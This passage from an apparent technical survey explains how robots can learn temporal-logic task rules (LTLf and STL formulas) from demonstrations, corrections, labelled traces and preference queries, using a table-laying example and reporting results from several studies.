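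Suppose the class contains only the four table-laying formulas, and the solver first finds "no bowl until the plate". If it then proposes "eventually both", the algorithm adds {bowl}, {plate} to the list. If it proposes "directly after", the algorithm adds { }, a trace in which nothing happens. No candidates remain, so the algorithm returns "no bowl until the plate". If the solver had found "eventually both" first, the algorithm would have returned that instead. None of the three order and completion rules is stricter than another, so the criterion doesn't determine which one is returned. The algorithm uses the bad traces on the list only to guide its search, and no person has judged them unacceptable.

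Strictness can also turn accidental timing into a requirement. The formula plate ∧ X bowl requires a plate to go down at the first moment and a bowl at the second. It is stricter than "no bowl until the plate" and has the same size, 4, if repeated parts count once. With the full range of LTLf formulas and a size limit of 4 or more, the algorithm therefore can't return "no bowl until the plate" after a single demonstration. A second demonstration with pauses, { }, {plate}, { }, {bowl}, rules out plate ∧ X bowl.

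To maintain the guarantee, the solver may have to consider traces of up to 2^(2^(n+1)) moments, or 2^2048 for n = 10, when it checks whether one formula accepts a trace that another rejects. In the experiments, the researchers capped the length at 8 moments, so the guarantee no longer held.

One experiment used 10,000 acceptable traces generated from each of 12 formulas, which were based on patterns catalogued by Dwyer and colleagues. Learned formulas were limited to size 10. In five cases, the learned formula was at least as strict as the true one. In the other seven, it accepted some trace that the true formula forbids, perhaps partly because two of the true formulas, as printed, were larger than the size limit. A simpler algorithm that relied only on artificial bad traces and a list of discarded formulas learned a sufficiently strict formula in three cases and took nearly three times as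 long on average. A formula can meet this standard by being much too strict, so the five successes don't show that the learner found the right rule.

The researchers also ran the algorithms on 10,000 traces from simulated drone flights. The learned formulas included "the drone either always glides or never glides" and "a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll". Both describe the flights, but neither is necessarily a requirement. If the drone can't turn without rolling, every flight it can make satisfies the yaw rule. A learner that prefers strict formulas picks up such regularities, whereas adding a clause that random behaviour always satisfies doesn't raise the gridworld likelihood.

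### When a finite set of labels is enough

Labels on unacceptable traces can eliminate formulas that are too loose, including "true". But if the concept class is infinite, several formulas that are not equivalent may still be consistent with even a large set of good and bad traces. Ten Cate and colleagues study when a finite set is enough. A set of labelled traces characterises a formula, relative to a concept class, if every formula in the class that is consistent with the labels is equivalent to it. Such a set is also called a teaching set.

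The formula p ∧ X p, which means that p holds at the first two moments, has such a set if the class contains only formulas built from p, q, X and ∧:

- {p}, {p} is acceptable.
- { }, {p} is unacceptable.
- {p}, { } is unacceptable.

Every formula in this class is a list of facts that must hold at particular moments. Because the formula accepts the first trace, the list can contain nothing except p at moment 1 and p at moment 2. Because it rejects the two unacceptable traces, the list must contain both. If the class also allows "or", the same labels no longer identify a single formula, because (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits them too.

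The formula F(p ∧ q) means that p and q hold together at some moment. Fortin and co-workers showed that no finite set of labelled traces is enough to identify it, even if formulas may use only F and ∧. The alternatives that remain are nested formulas such as F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F(p ∧ F q))). Any trace in which p and q hold together satisfies all of them, because the same moment can serve every step. If p and q never hold together, each step needs a new moment, so a trace cannot satisfy a formula with more steps than the trace has moments. For any finite set of correctly labelled traces, a long enough nested formula therefore agrees with F(p ∧ q) on every trace.

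Ten Cate and colleagues determine exactly which sets of operators avoid this problem on finite traces, assuming a vocabulary of at least two propositions. In their list, "later" means "at some moment after this one". Every formula in a class has a finite teaching set only if all the operators and constants the class allows appear on a single line:

- later, X, ∧, true
- F, ∨, true, false
- F, ¬, true, false
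- F, later, X, true
- X, ¬
- later, ¬

Every class with "until", and every class with both "and" and "or", contains at least one formula that can't be pinned down, though it may be possible to pin down others in the same class.

A size limit solves the problem in principle, because it makes the class finite. Ruling out each formula that is not equivalent to the target then takes at most one trace that separates the two. Roy and Huang prove that if a class contains N groups of equivalent formulas, their learner needs at most N − 1 well-chosen labels after its initial sample. If the learner can ask only about traces that the environment allows, N counts groups of formulas that are equivalent on those traces. N can then be smaller, but the learner cannot distinguish the target from formulas that differ from it only on other traces.

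A fixed order of preference among formulas also helps. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that even for all of LTL on finite traces, some learner can identify any formula from a suitable finite sample. One such learner goes through a list of all formulas and returns the first that fits, so the sample only has to rule out the finitely many formulas earlier in the list. For F(p ∧ q), the nested rivals that survive are so long that they can all come later in the list. A prior over formulas breaks ties in a similar way, but both methods' answers depend partly on a choice made before seeing any data.

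### Lava that never appears

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that if a task includes avoiding lava but the workspace contains none, a learner cannot infer that rule from demonstrations. Every behavior in that workspace satisfies "never touch lava", which makes the rule equivalent to "true" there, so additional successful demonstrations would not help.

A related problem affected their own search for automata. They planned only 15 steps ahead, so in their grid, reaching one tile effectively ended the episode. Automata that differed only in what they accepted after that tile led to indistinguishable behaviour, and many received exactly the same score. Episode length, like the rest of the environment, therefore affects which automata can be told apart.

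Demonstrations can leave it unclear whether the task has a rule against lava, even when the grid contains lava. If the lava is in a far corner and the robot has a direct route to the recharging tile, a competent demonstrator will probably take that route either way. A person could settle the question by labelling one trace that crosses the lava, but a successful demonstrator has no reason to go near it.

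The learner still has to return a formula, and how it ranks the candidates determines what the robot does in the next workspace. If it ranks shorter formulas higher, it will leave out the lava rule, because "recharge" fits the demonstrations just as well. If it ranks stricter formulas higher and the size limit allows it, it may forbid every colour that never appeared in the demonstrations, which would keep the robot out of the lava but also off a harmless green tile.

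### Varied environments and deliberate teaching

Demonstrations in several environments can distinguish formulas that no amount of data from one environment could. Two formulas remain indistinguishable because of the environments only if they are equivalent relative to every environment in the collection, so adding an environment can separate more formulas but cannot make a separated pair equivalent again.

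Under the gridworld likelihood from 2017, five demonstrations in a grid without lava would give "avoid lava" no advantage over "true". In a grid where random actions avoid lava only a quarter of the time, five demonstrations that never touch it would favour "avoid lava" by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024.

However, the environments have to vary in ways that distinguish the formulas. Demonstrations from a hundred kitchens will not separate "eventually a plate" from "no bowl until the plate" if every kitchen keeps the bowls under the plates. In a kitchen with a separate shelf for bowls, people can lay either one first. If someone lays a bowl first and the result is acceptable, the order rule is wrong, but if everyone still lays the plate first, they may be following a rule or a habit.

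Deliberate teaching is more direct, because the teacher chooses traces that rule out wrong formulas. A teacher can pause between the plate and the bowl to show that timing is unimportant, or lay the bowl first and label the attempt unacceptable to show that order matters. But a complete teaching set can be impractically large. Ten Cate and colleagues cite a proof by Fortin and co-workers that its size can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the formula, even for formulas built only from "later" and "and".

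Ten Cate and colleagues also propose labelling patterns that each stand for many traces. Two labelled patterns characterise F(p ∧ q) among all LTL formulas over p and q on finite traces. One covers all traces in which p and q hold together at some moment, labelled acceptable, and the other covers all other traces, labelled unacceptable. A person who can label these two patterns has practically stated the rule already.

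A teacher also needs to know which formulas the learner might infer instead of the right one. People who just want a table laid properly will rarely know this. A learner that keeps a version space keeps track of the remaining candidates, so it can choose traces that distinguish them, and the person only has to judge those traces.

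## Revising a learned formula from corrections and counterexamples

Sooner or later a learner has to commit to a formula, and a robot has to act on it. If the formula is wrong, the person may find out only when the robot does something they don't want. They can respond in several ways:

- They can label a whole trace. If the formula classifies that trace differently, the trace is a counterexample.
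- They can edit the robot's run, for instance by swapping two steps. The learner then has a pair of traces, one before the edit and one after.
- They can edit the rule itself, for instance by adding "no bowl until the plate".

A robot that follows its formula produces only traces that the formula accepts, so an objection to one of its runs shows that the formula is too loose. If the formula is too strict, as with the extra fork-before-spoon rule, the robot still lays the table properly, so watching it doesn't reveal the error. To reveal it, the person has to supply an acceptable trace that the formula rejects.

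### Reversing the bowl and the plate

Suppose a robot has learned "eventually both" and puts down the bowl and then the plate, and a person corrects the run by reversing the order. If the robot's run was unacceptable and the corrected run is acceptable, the pair eliminates two of the four table-laying formulas, "true" and "eventually both", because they accept both runs. The two rules about order, ¬bowl U plate and G(plate → X bowl), remain because they accept only the corrected run. Another demonstration of plate-then-bowl would have eliminated none of the four formulas, since they all accept it.

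The advantage comes partly from having an unacceptable trace at all and partly from how similar the two traces are. If the robot laid the bowl first and also knocked over a candle in the only unacceptable run, the learner could attribute the label to the candle. In an edited pair, the parts the person left unchanged cannot explain the different labels because they appear in both traces.

However, people sometimes correct a run that was already good enough. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assumes only that the person prefers the corrected behaviour to the original. Under this weaker assumption, the pair of runs no longer rules out "eventually both", because someone can find both orders acceptable and still prefer one. The learner would have to ask the person whether the original run was unacceptable, or treat its being unacceptable as uncertain.

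The trace before the edit may also be incomplete. If the person stops the robot just before it puts down the bowl, the recording contains no mistake. Wang therefore compares the correction with the part of the plan that the robot never carried out. A formula learner could similarly join the recorded part to the planned part and label the result unacceptable.

Wang tested this approach on 876 corrections from 120 people. Pairs of corrected and planned behaviour were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. Pairs built from the moments before the intervention, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour was getting worse, were better for predicting when people would step in. The method learns numerical values rather than formulas. Wang notes that interventions don't always coincide with real failures, so a formula learner shouldn't assume that the robot broke a rule at the moment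 the person stepped in.

The corrections came from a larger study with 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections, according to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026). The robot followed preset paths and did not learn from the participants, so the data show how people correct a robot but not how they respond once its behavior starts to change.

### Proposing a formula and receiving a counterexample

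Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, give a simple loop for revising an LTLf formula:

1. Find a smallest formula that fits all the examples so far (none at first), using a SAT solver much as Neider and Gavran do.
2. Propose the formula. If it is right, stop.
3. If it is wrong, add a counterexample and return to step 1.

Suppose the intended rule is ¬bowl U plate and the learner starts with the edited pair. Counting ¬bowl as one node, the loop could go like this:

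| Proposed formula | Meaning | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| plate | A plate goes down at the first moment | { }, {plate}, {bowl} is acceptable |
| ¬bowl | No bowl goes down at the first moment | { }, {bowl}, {plate} is unacceptable |
| F G bowl | A bowl goes down at the last moment | {plate}, {bowl}, { } is acceptable |
| ¬bowl U plate | No bowl goes down until a plate does | none |

The solver might take longer to find that formula, because F G ¬plate ("no plate goes down at the last moment") also fits all five traces and is the same size.

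Each counterexample rules out at least the formula just proposed, and there are finitely many formulas of each size, so the loop eventually reaches a formula equivalent to the right one. Camacho and McIlraith prove that the number of queries is at most exponential in the size of the target formula. In their tests on six small formulas, the loop needed 5 to 11 examples and took at most half a second. For p U q, which has the same shape as the bowl rule, it needed 7. The number of examples grew roughly linearly with formula size, but the running time rose sharply above size 8.

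In these tests, a program that already had the target formula supplied all the counterexamples. It could build an automaton for the traces on which the target and the proposal disagreed, then search it for one. A person would have to understand the proposed formula, compare it with what they want, and either find a trace on which the two differ or be sure that there is none. Someone who could do that reliably could probably write the formula themselves. In practice, the person is more likely to watch a few runs and object if something looks wrong, but a lack of objections doesn't show that the formula is right. The next section covers an easier method, in which the learner chooses the traces and the person only labels them.

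### Keeping as much of the old formula as possible

The loop starts each search from scratch, so one counterexample can change the whole formula. In the table above, the learner switches from a rule about plates to a rule about bowls. This is a problem if the person was happy with most of the old formula.

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, offer an alternative. With their tool, ATLAS, users can add two things to the labelled traces:

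- Constraints on the formula's syntax tree. For example, the formula must have the form G(φ → F ψ), with no temporal operators inside φ or ψ.
- Objectives in order of priority. For example, the formula should mention certain propositions as often as possible, and then be as small as possible.

ATLAS turns the whole problem into a MaxSAT problem and finds the best formula up to a size limit that the user sets.

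When ATLAS repairs a formula, its first objective is to keep as many links between nodes of the old syntax tree as possible, and its second is to keep the new formula small. In one example, a robot arm follows the rule F green ∧ G ¬red, which means it must reach the green region and never enter the red one. The designer then decides that the arm should also visit a blue region, and labels traces by whether it does. If the traces differ in no other way, F blue fits them all, so a learner that starts from scratch could drop the ban on red. ATLAS returns F green ∧ G ¬red ∧ F blue, which keeps all five links of the old tree and adds three.

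This protects the old clauses but doesn't help much in choosing the new one. If the robot starts with F plate ∧ F bowl and receives the edited pair, one of the smallest repairs is (F plate ∧ F bowl) ∧ plate, which keeps both old requirements but adds that a plate must be put down at the first moment.

ATLAS can also loosen a rule that is too strict. Zhang and colleagues take a radiation machine whose spreader must be in place whenever it is in X-ray mode, and relax the rule so that it applies only when the beam fires:

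G(xray → spreader) becomes G(xray ∧ fired → spreader)

The user lets ATLAS change a rule only by adding conditions before the implication arrow or alternatives after it. Either change makes the rule easier to satisfy, so the new rule accepts every trace that the old one did.

Zhang and colleagues compared ATLAS with Neider and Gavran's SAT program, which listed formulas until it reached an expected one, and with LTLSketcher, which fills gaps in a template. Each tool had three minutes per problem.

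| Problems solved | ATLAS | Neider and Gavran's program | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a formula | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Loosening a rule | 53 of 78 | 30 of 78 | 11 of 78 |
| Rules for a two-process algorithm | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Rules for a voting machine | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

ATLAS took 37 seconds on average to repair a formula. The setup of the comparison favoured ATLAS, because Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which formulas counted as solutions and only ATLAS could use the old formula as a guide. The results therefore mostly show how much an old formula narrows the search. Each problem had three propositions and 4 to 16 traces from a simulator. Writing the constraints takes some knowledge of first-order logic, and Zhang and colleagues say the tool is mainly for experts.

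A small change to a formula can have a large effect on behaviour. Changing F plate to G plate replaces one operator, but the new rule requires a plate to go down at every moment. *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (2022) measures a repair by how many behaviours it removes, not by how much the formula changes, and removes as few as possible. This approach would work poorly for learning from a single bad run, because the smallest repair would forbid only that exact run, and the robot could still make the same mistake after a brief pause.

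*Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) repairs an existing formula by keeping the top of its syntax tree and opening gaps below it. A solver fills the gaps with subformulas of limited depth that fit the traces, so the learner has some freedom to generalise but cannot replace the whole formula.

Language models can also revise specifications. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) gave several models a specification they had written and every stretch of recorded behaviour that it got wrong. After one round of repair, Fable recovered fully, Haiku could not use the feedback, and Sonnet's result varied between runs. The specifications were programs rather than LTL formulas, and the feedback was complete and correct, which a person's objections rarely are.

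### What people do when they correct a robot

There don't seem to be any published experiments in which people edited a robot's runs and the system revised an LTL or STL formula in response. The closest is *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), in which people taught a robot to set a dinner table and judged runs that the learner had chosen.

More evidence exists on people giving a robot new rules. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong* (van Waveren, Pek and colleagues, 2022), 28 people, most with little programming experience, saw three failures of a simulated kitchen robot: it ran out of tomato slices for a salad, ran out of wheat flour for a cake, and got stuck on a carpet while delivering coffee. They explained each failure and wrote a rule to prevent it.

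| Task | Understood the failure | Wrote a correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 79% | 71% |
| Cake | 71% | 61% |
| Coffee | 82% | 61% |

The researchers turned some of the answers into shields, which block or replace the robot's actions, and retrained the robot with them. With a correct shield, it learned the coffee task in 24 episodes on average. Without one, it learned the task only when the researchers added a penalty for stepping on the carpet.

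Some wrong answers were easy to detect. One participant told the robot to deal with the missing tomato slice by fetching a plate and then a tomato slice, which sent it into an endless loop. A wrong answer to the coffee problem, which was to move down, right and up, was harder to detect because it happened to work in that kitchen. The robot learned faster and earned more reward with this shield than with the correct one, but the instruction could fail in a different kitchen. A correction can therefore fix the failure a person sees without stating the general rule, which here would be G ¬carpet in temporal logic.

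The participants wrote their rules in plain English and then tried to build them from visual programming blocks. Even those whose written answers were correct struggled with the blocks. Tumova and colleagues review other ways to edit a formula directly, including structured English, graphical interfaces and translation by language models. With a direct edit, the learner does not have to infer which rule the person has in mind, but the rule or its translation can still be wrong.

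It is also unclear whether revising a task saves people any effort. *Towards Online Learning from Corrective Demonstrations* (2018) proposed comparing how many demonstrations people need to correct a task model with how many they need to build one from scratch, but reports no results. In a user study in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants were asked whether a correction had spoiled parts of the task that were already right. Studies of formula repair could include the same question.

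### Mistaken corrections and changes of mind

Camacho and McIlraith's loop and ATLAS both assume that every label is correct. If a trace receives both a positive and a negative label, no formula fits, so the loop keeps trying larger formulas forever. The MaxSAT learners described earlier can ignore a few labels, but they may also ignore a valid correction.

Asking several people can help. In the kitchen study, correct answers tended to resemble each other, and grouping answers by their wording classified 83% of them correctly. But this works only when people want the same thing, so other people's answers are little help in learning how one person likes their table laid.

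Averaging works well when only a number in the rule is in doubt, such as the smallest distance θ that a robot must keep from people in the STL formula G(d ≥ θ). Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show people examples of a robot's behaviour and use their feedback to adjust such numbers. Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, explains the update. People rate the behaviour on a scale from "very unsafe" to "very safe", and the method converts each rating into a suggested value. If the current belief has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and n suggestions have mean x̄ and variance σ², the new mean is

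(μ₀/σ₀² + n x̄/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

If the current belief is 1.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and four suggestions average 1.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.4 m each, the two sources have equal weight and the new mean is 1.25 m. If one of the four people had mistakenly suggested a value 1 m lower, the new mean would be 1.125 m, assuming the same variance, so the mistake would change the result by only 0.125 m.

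In a simulated moon landing, the method still found the right limit on engine use when half of the simulated feedback was random, although it needed more episodes. Marta and colleagues also ran two user studies with a mobile robot, and people perceived the resulting behaviour as safe. Their method adjusts numbers in a fixed rule, so it could not discover that the plate has to go down before the bowl. Averaging also doesn't remove a mistake that most people share.

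A change of mind is harder to handle because the old labels were correct when the person gave them. Suppose someone has always wanted the plate first and now moves the bowl ahead of it. This may be a slip or a new preference. The order may also depend on whether soup is being served, in which case both labels are right and the vocabulary needs a proposition for soup. A single correction can't distinguish these cases, so the learner would have to ask or wait for more corrections.

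If the preference has changed, deleting every old label would also discard the evidence that the table needs both a plate and a bowl. A learner could instead keep the old formula, drop the old traces, and make the smallest repair that fits the new ones. That would preserve the requirements the person still wants, but also any mistaken rules that the new traces don't contradict.

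## Asking a person to label traces that tell formulas apart

A learner with several candidate formulas left can construct a trace that some of them accept and others reject, then ask the person to label it instead of waiting for a correction.

Research on learning automata uses two standard kinds of question. The teacher answers a membership query by saying whether a trace is acceptable, and an equivalence query by saying whether a proposed automaton or formula is correct. If it is incorrect, the teacher must also give a trace that it misclassifies. Angluin's L\* algorithm, from 1987, uses both kinds of query to learn deterministic finite automata. Camacho and McIlraith's loop depends on equivalence queries, which require more formal skill than most people have. Roy and Huang avoid them with a learner for LTLf that uses only membership queries and some optional questions in plain language.

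### A delivery robot learns its rule

Roy and Huang's example is the delivery rule G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), which requires a later delivery after every pickup and before the next one. A program with access to the rule simulates the user. It first accepts the trace {pickup}, {deliver} and rejects the one-step trace {pickup, deliver}, in which the robot does both at once. The learner then queries whether something required is missing, and the simulated user returns the hint that a delivery should follow a pickup. The hint is turned into the formula G(pickup → F deliver), which is true of the task but incomplete.

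The learner then works as follows:

1. List the formulas that are consistent with the labels so far, adding larger formulas one size at a time. Take one of the smallest as the hypothesis.
2. Pick another formula from the list as a rival.
3. Look for a trace on which the hypothesis and the rival disagree. If none exists, the two are equivalent, so delete the rival without asking anything.
4. If there is such a trace, ask the person to label it. Whatever the label, it contradicts one of the two formulas. If it contradicts the hypothesis, the rival becomes the new hypothesis.
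5. Delete every other formula that the label contradicts, and go back to step 2 until no rivals remain.

At one point in the run, the hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires a delivery at some moment after each pickup, and the rival is the intended rule. The trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} satisfies the hypothesis but violates the rival. The user rejects this trace, so the intended rule becomes the hypothesis, and the learner returns it once no distinguishable rival remains. The run takes 16 labels, including the two at the start, compared with 20 without the hint.

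### Finding a trace on which two formulas disagree

In step 3, the learner first checks a pool of up to 5,000 short traces. If the formulas agree on all of them, it needs a method that either finds a longer trace on which they disagree or proves that none exists. One option is to translate both formulas into automata, run them side by side and search for a point where exactly one accepts.

Roy and Huang mostly use another option, formula progression, which reads a trace one moment at a time and rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace must satisfy. For p U q, where p and q are atomic propositions or their negations, there are three cases:

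- If q holds now, the requirement is met and becomes "true".
- If q fails and p holds, p U q is still required.
- If both fail, the requirement becomes "false".

A rule that starts with G stays in force, and progression adds whatever the current moment requires of the future. Here is the delivery example, with R₁ for the looser rule and R₂ for the intended one:

| Moment read | Left of R₁ = G(pickup → F X deliver) | Left of R₂ = G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) |
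|---|---|---|
| {pickup} | R₁ ∧ F deliver | R₂ ∧ (¬pickup U deliver) |
| {pickup} | R₁ ∧ F deliver | false |
| {deliver} | R₁ | false |

If the trace stops after the third moment, R₁ has nothing left to check, so the looser rule accepts the trace and the intended rule rejects it.

The search tries every possible next moment in this way, shortest traces first. It drops a branch when the two remaining requirements are identical, because no continuation could then tell the formulas apart. Only finitely many pairs of requirements can arise, so the search also ends when the formulas are equivalent. In 100 test runs, the automata led to the same questions and took up to 13% longer.

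### How many labels the learner needs

Each answer removes at least one group of equivalent formulas, so narrowing N groups to one takes at most N − 1 questions after the initial sample. In practice, an answer usually removes far more than one group.

Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. For 20 of them, the learner could query any trace over three propositions ("free" traces). For the other 16, it could query only traces that can occur in one of four small environments (an office, a taxi grid and two versions of DoorKey). Each run began with ten random labelled traces. In all 180 runs, the learner found a formula equivalent to the target, or equivalent relative to the environment. It needed 6.2 further labels on average for free traces and 2.5 in environments. The 2.5 may be too low because it assumes ten initial labels. Some environment runs used only five labels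 in total, perhaps because some of the random traces were duplicates.

For the largest targets, the learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas but needed 20.9 labels on average, including the first ten. Cutting 5.1 million formulas down to one by repeated halving takes about 22 steps, so the learner used about as many labels as it would have if each one had halved the list. This comparison is rough because many of the formulas are equivalent. Choosing rivals to split the list as evenly as possible made little difference. For free traces, it took 15.7 labels on average, compared with 16.2 when the learner took the smallest rivals first.

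Stopping early did much more harm. When the learner stopped after three rivals in a row produced no question, it missed the target in up to 36 of 100 free runs and 40 of 80 environment runs. Often all three rivals were rewordings of the hypothesis.

No person took part in these experiments, and the simulated teacher never made a mistake. Roy and Huang also set the learner's size limit at the target formula's size plus one, a number a real user couldn't supply. If the limit is too low, the learner may return a smaller formula that fits every label but is wrong. Time and memory use grow quickly as the limit rises. For a target of size 7, raising the limit from 8 to 9 increased the number of generated formulas to 31.4 million in one run, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory.

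A SAT solver can search for consistent formulas without storing them all, and needed only 0.6 GB at that limit. But it was slower at every size. For targets of size 7 with the limit at 8, it took 22.4 seconds, compared with 8.8. With the limit at 9, it finished only two of eight runs within ten minutes. It had already found the right formula in all eight, and spent the rest of the time ruling out different encodings of equivalent formulas.

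### Testing the final formula

The learner can check its final formula by drawing P new traces at random and asking the person to label them. If the formula misclassifies more than a share ε of such traces, it passes all P tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^P, which is less than e^(−εP). Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives

ε = ln(1/δ) / P

This is a "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee. With δ = 0.05 and 60 tests, ε is 3.0/60 = 0.05, so a formula that is wrong on more than 5% of traces has less than a 5% chance of passing. Lowering ε to 1% takes 300 tests, many times the number of labels the learner needed to find the formula.

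Roy and Huang applied this test to the runs that had stopped early. On free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. The wrong formulas that passed disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs. These errors could still matter because a robot that plans its actions to satisfy the formula doesn't act at random, and its plan may produce one of the rare traces on which the formula is wrong.

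### Hints that rank and hints that prune

Roy and Huang's learner can request hints at two levels. At the first level, the person says what kind of problem they see: undesired behaviour, missing behaviour, events in the wrong order, an unfinished task, or something that happens too often or too rarely. At the second, they state the requirement, as the delivery robot's user did. A language model could then translate the statement into a formula, although Roy and Huang assumed in their experiments that the translation was available.

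The learner can use a hint to rank or prune formulas. Ranking changes only the order in which the learner compares rivals. With pruning, the learner searches only formulas that fit the hint, unless none of them is consistent with the labels, in which case it widens the search. The table shows the effect of first-level hints when the learner compares all rivals.

| Hint | Free: targets found | Free: labels | Environments: targets found | Environments: labels |
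|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100 | 16.2 | 80 of 80 | 12.5 |
| Correct, ranking | 100 of 100 | 16.0 | 80 of 80 | 12.4 |
| Correct, pruning | 100 of 100 | 14.6 | 80 of 80 | 10.5 |
| Wrong, ranking | 100 of 100 | 15.7 | 80 of 80 | 12.6 |
| Wrong, pruning | 74 of 100 | 13.7 | 43 of 80 | 8.8 |

Correct pruning hints save at most 16% of the labels, or about two questions, but a wrong one can prevent the learner from finding the target. Wrong pruning hints also shorten the session, so a quick finish isn't a sign of success. Second-level hints, which the learner used only for pruning, saved about two labels when they were correct, but when they were wrong, the learner found the target in only 58 of 100 free runs.

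Some of these failures are technicalities. When the target was G F a, the wrong hint F a led the learner to F G a, which differs from the target only on the empty trace. Still, ranking seems the better default for hints from people, who may describe their own rules imprecisely.

### Letting the robot perform the doubtful run

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, the learner keeps a posterior over formulas from the dinner-table template, and the robot performs each run for a person to label. The method uses uncertainty sampling, choosing the run whose label is hardest to predict. The predicted probability that a run is acceptable is the total posterior probability of the formulas it satisfies, and the robot aims for a run where this is as close to 0.5 as possible.

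For example, suppose the robot is considering two formulas, both of which require placing the bowl and forbid placing the fork. One, with probability 0.3, also requires placing the plate before the bowl, and the other, with probability 0.7, doesn't mention the plate. Both accept a run that places the plate and then the bowl, so the predicted probability that this run is acceptable is 1. Both reject any run that places the fork, so the probability for those runs is 0. Only the second formula accepts placing the bowl alone, so that run has a probability of 0.7. This is the closest to 0.5, so the robot performs that run and asks the person to label it. If the robot were only trying to do the task well, it would place the plate first to satisfy both formulas, and would not learn whether the plate was necessary.

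The simulations compared three ways of following up two demonstrations: runs the robot chose because it was uncertain about them, runs made of random actions, and further correct demonstrations. They covered 200 simulated tasks for each number of follow-ups from one to six. The robot's chosen runs led to beliefs closest to the true formula, and their advantage grew with the number of follow-ups. Further demonstrations made the learner just as confident as the chosen runs did, but often wrong, probably because repeated examples favoured overly strict formulas. The researchers drew the true formulas from the learner's own prior, which suited the learner.

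The researchers also ran a user study in which 15 people taught a real robot in person and 12 taught it remotely. Each person gave two demonstrations, judged three runs chosen by the robot and then watched three test runs. The robot set the table correctly in every test run. In the first task, which used all five objects, the most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of 21 people. In the second task, where the fork and knife were optional and the small plate was forbidden, the most probable formula was right for only two of six.

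As with the fork-before-spoon rule, a wrong formula can still produce a properly laid table. The study had no group that gave only demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much the robot's questions helped. The participants also taught rules the researchers had given them, which is probably easier than judging runs against a preference they had never put into words.

### One sentence and one example

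Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, ask for less at the start. With their tool, LtlTalk, a user types a command such as "take one red item from (7,4)" and steers a simulated robot through it once. The tool then creates its own unacceptable traces from two assumptions about the user:

- The user stops as soon as the task is done, so every shorter beginning of the demonstration must be unacceptable.
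- The user does no unnecessary work, so if they pick up two items, picking up only one must be unacceptable.

A solver finds five formulas that fit these traces, giving priority to short ones that match the words of the command. To choose among them, LtlTalk can change the world as well as the robot's actions. In the red-item example, it shows a world with only a green triangle at (7,4) and has the robot take it. The user rejects this, which rules out "take one item of any colour". In another world with two red items, the robot takes one without crossing a wet tile. The user accepts, which rules out "take every red item" and "cross a wet tile first". If the original world held only one red item, no run in it could have ruled out "take every red item".

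Gavran and colleagues ran LtlTalk five times on each of ten tasks. It found the intended formula in 38 of the 50 runs, after an average of 2.4 judgements. Before any judgements, the top-ranked formula was right in only 15 runs. The tool succeeded in 9 runs without the typed command and in 16 without the assumption about stopping promptly. The evaluation included no user study.

LtlTalk considers only its five candidates, so if the right formula isn't among them, the user's answers can't lead to it. In one task, the robot had to get an item from each of two places in any order. Even when the size limit was high enough for the right formula, LtlTalk concluded that the robot had to visit the places in the order the user had demonstrated. A second example fixed this. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) applies the same combination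 of description, demonstrations and questions to STL.

### Numerical thresholds

STL formulas can include numerical thresholds, which a learner can estimate from a person's labels. Suppose a robot must always stay at least θ metres from people, and θ is somewhere between 0 and 2 m. A learner can show a run whose closest approach is 1 m, and the label halves the range. After five such labels, the range is about 6 cm wide. By then, though, the person has to decide whether two nearly identical runs should get different labels, and few people have a threshold that precise.

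Linard and Tumova's *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) avoids this difficulty by querying the system under study instead of a person. As Roy and Huang describe it, the learner builds a decision tree from labelled signals and measures how far its current formula is from the target. It converged in the experiments, but there is no proof that it always will. KTH's *STL Satisfaction Visualization for Temporal Logic Inference*, a thesis proposal that Linard co-supervised, suggests adding a human expert who would judge plotted signals and draw new ones.

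### Mixing labels with comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two traces is better than to say whether either is good enough. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Ameesh Shah (not Ankit Shah of the dinner-table work), Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) let the learner ask both kinds of question. They assume nobody prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one. If a person prefers trace y to trace x, the learner can therefore discard every candidate that accepts x and rejects y.

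In the example with four table-laying formulas, a person might compare the trace {bowl}, {plate} with the trace {plate}. If they prefer the trace with only a plate, "eventually both" is wrong, because it accepts the other trace and rejects this one. If they prefer the trace with the bowl first, "no bowl until the plate" is wrong. Either preference removes one formula, whereas labels on both traces would leave only one of the four. The person may also find the traces equally good or impossible to compare.

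The learner assigns a penalty to each label and each comparison and chooses between them according to how many candidates each is likely to remove. Shah and colleagues tested it on the gridworld drying rule, with automata as candidates and a simulated teacher. Each time they doubled the penalty for a label, the learner requested roughly two more comparisons for every label it avoided. L\* needed 11 labels, and the new learner could use fewer. Both also needed equivalence queries.

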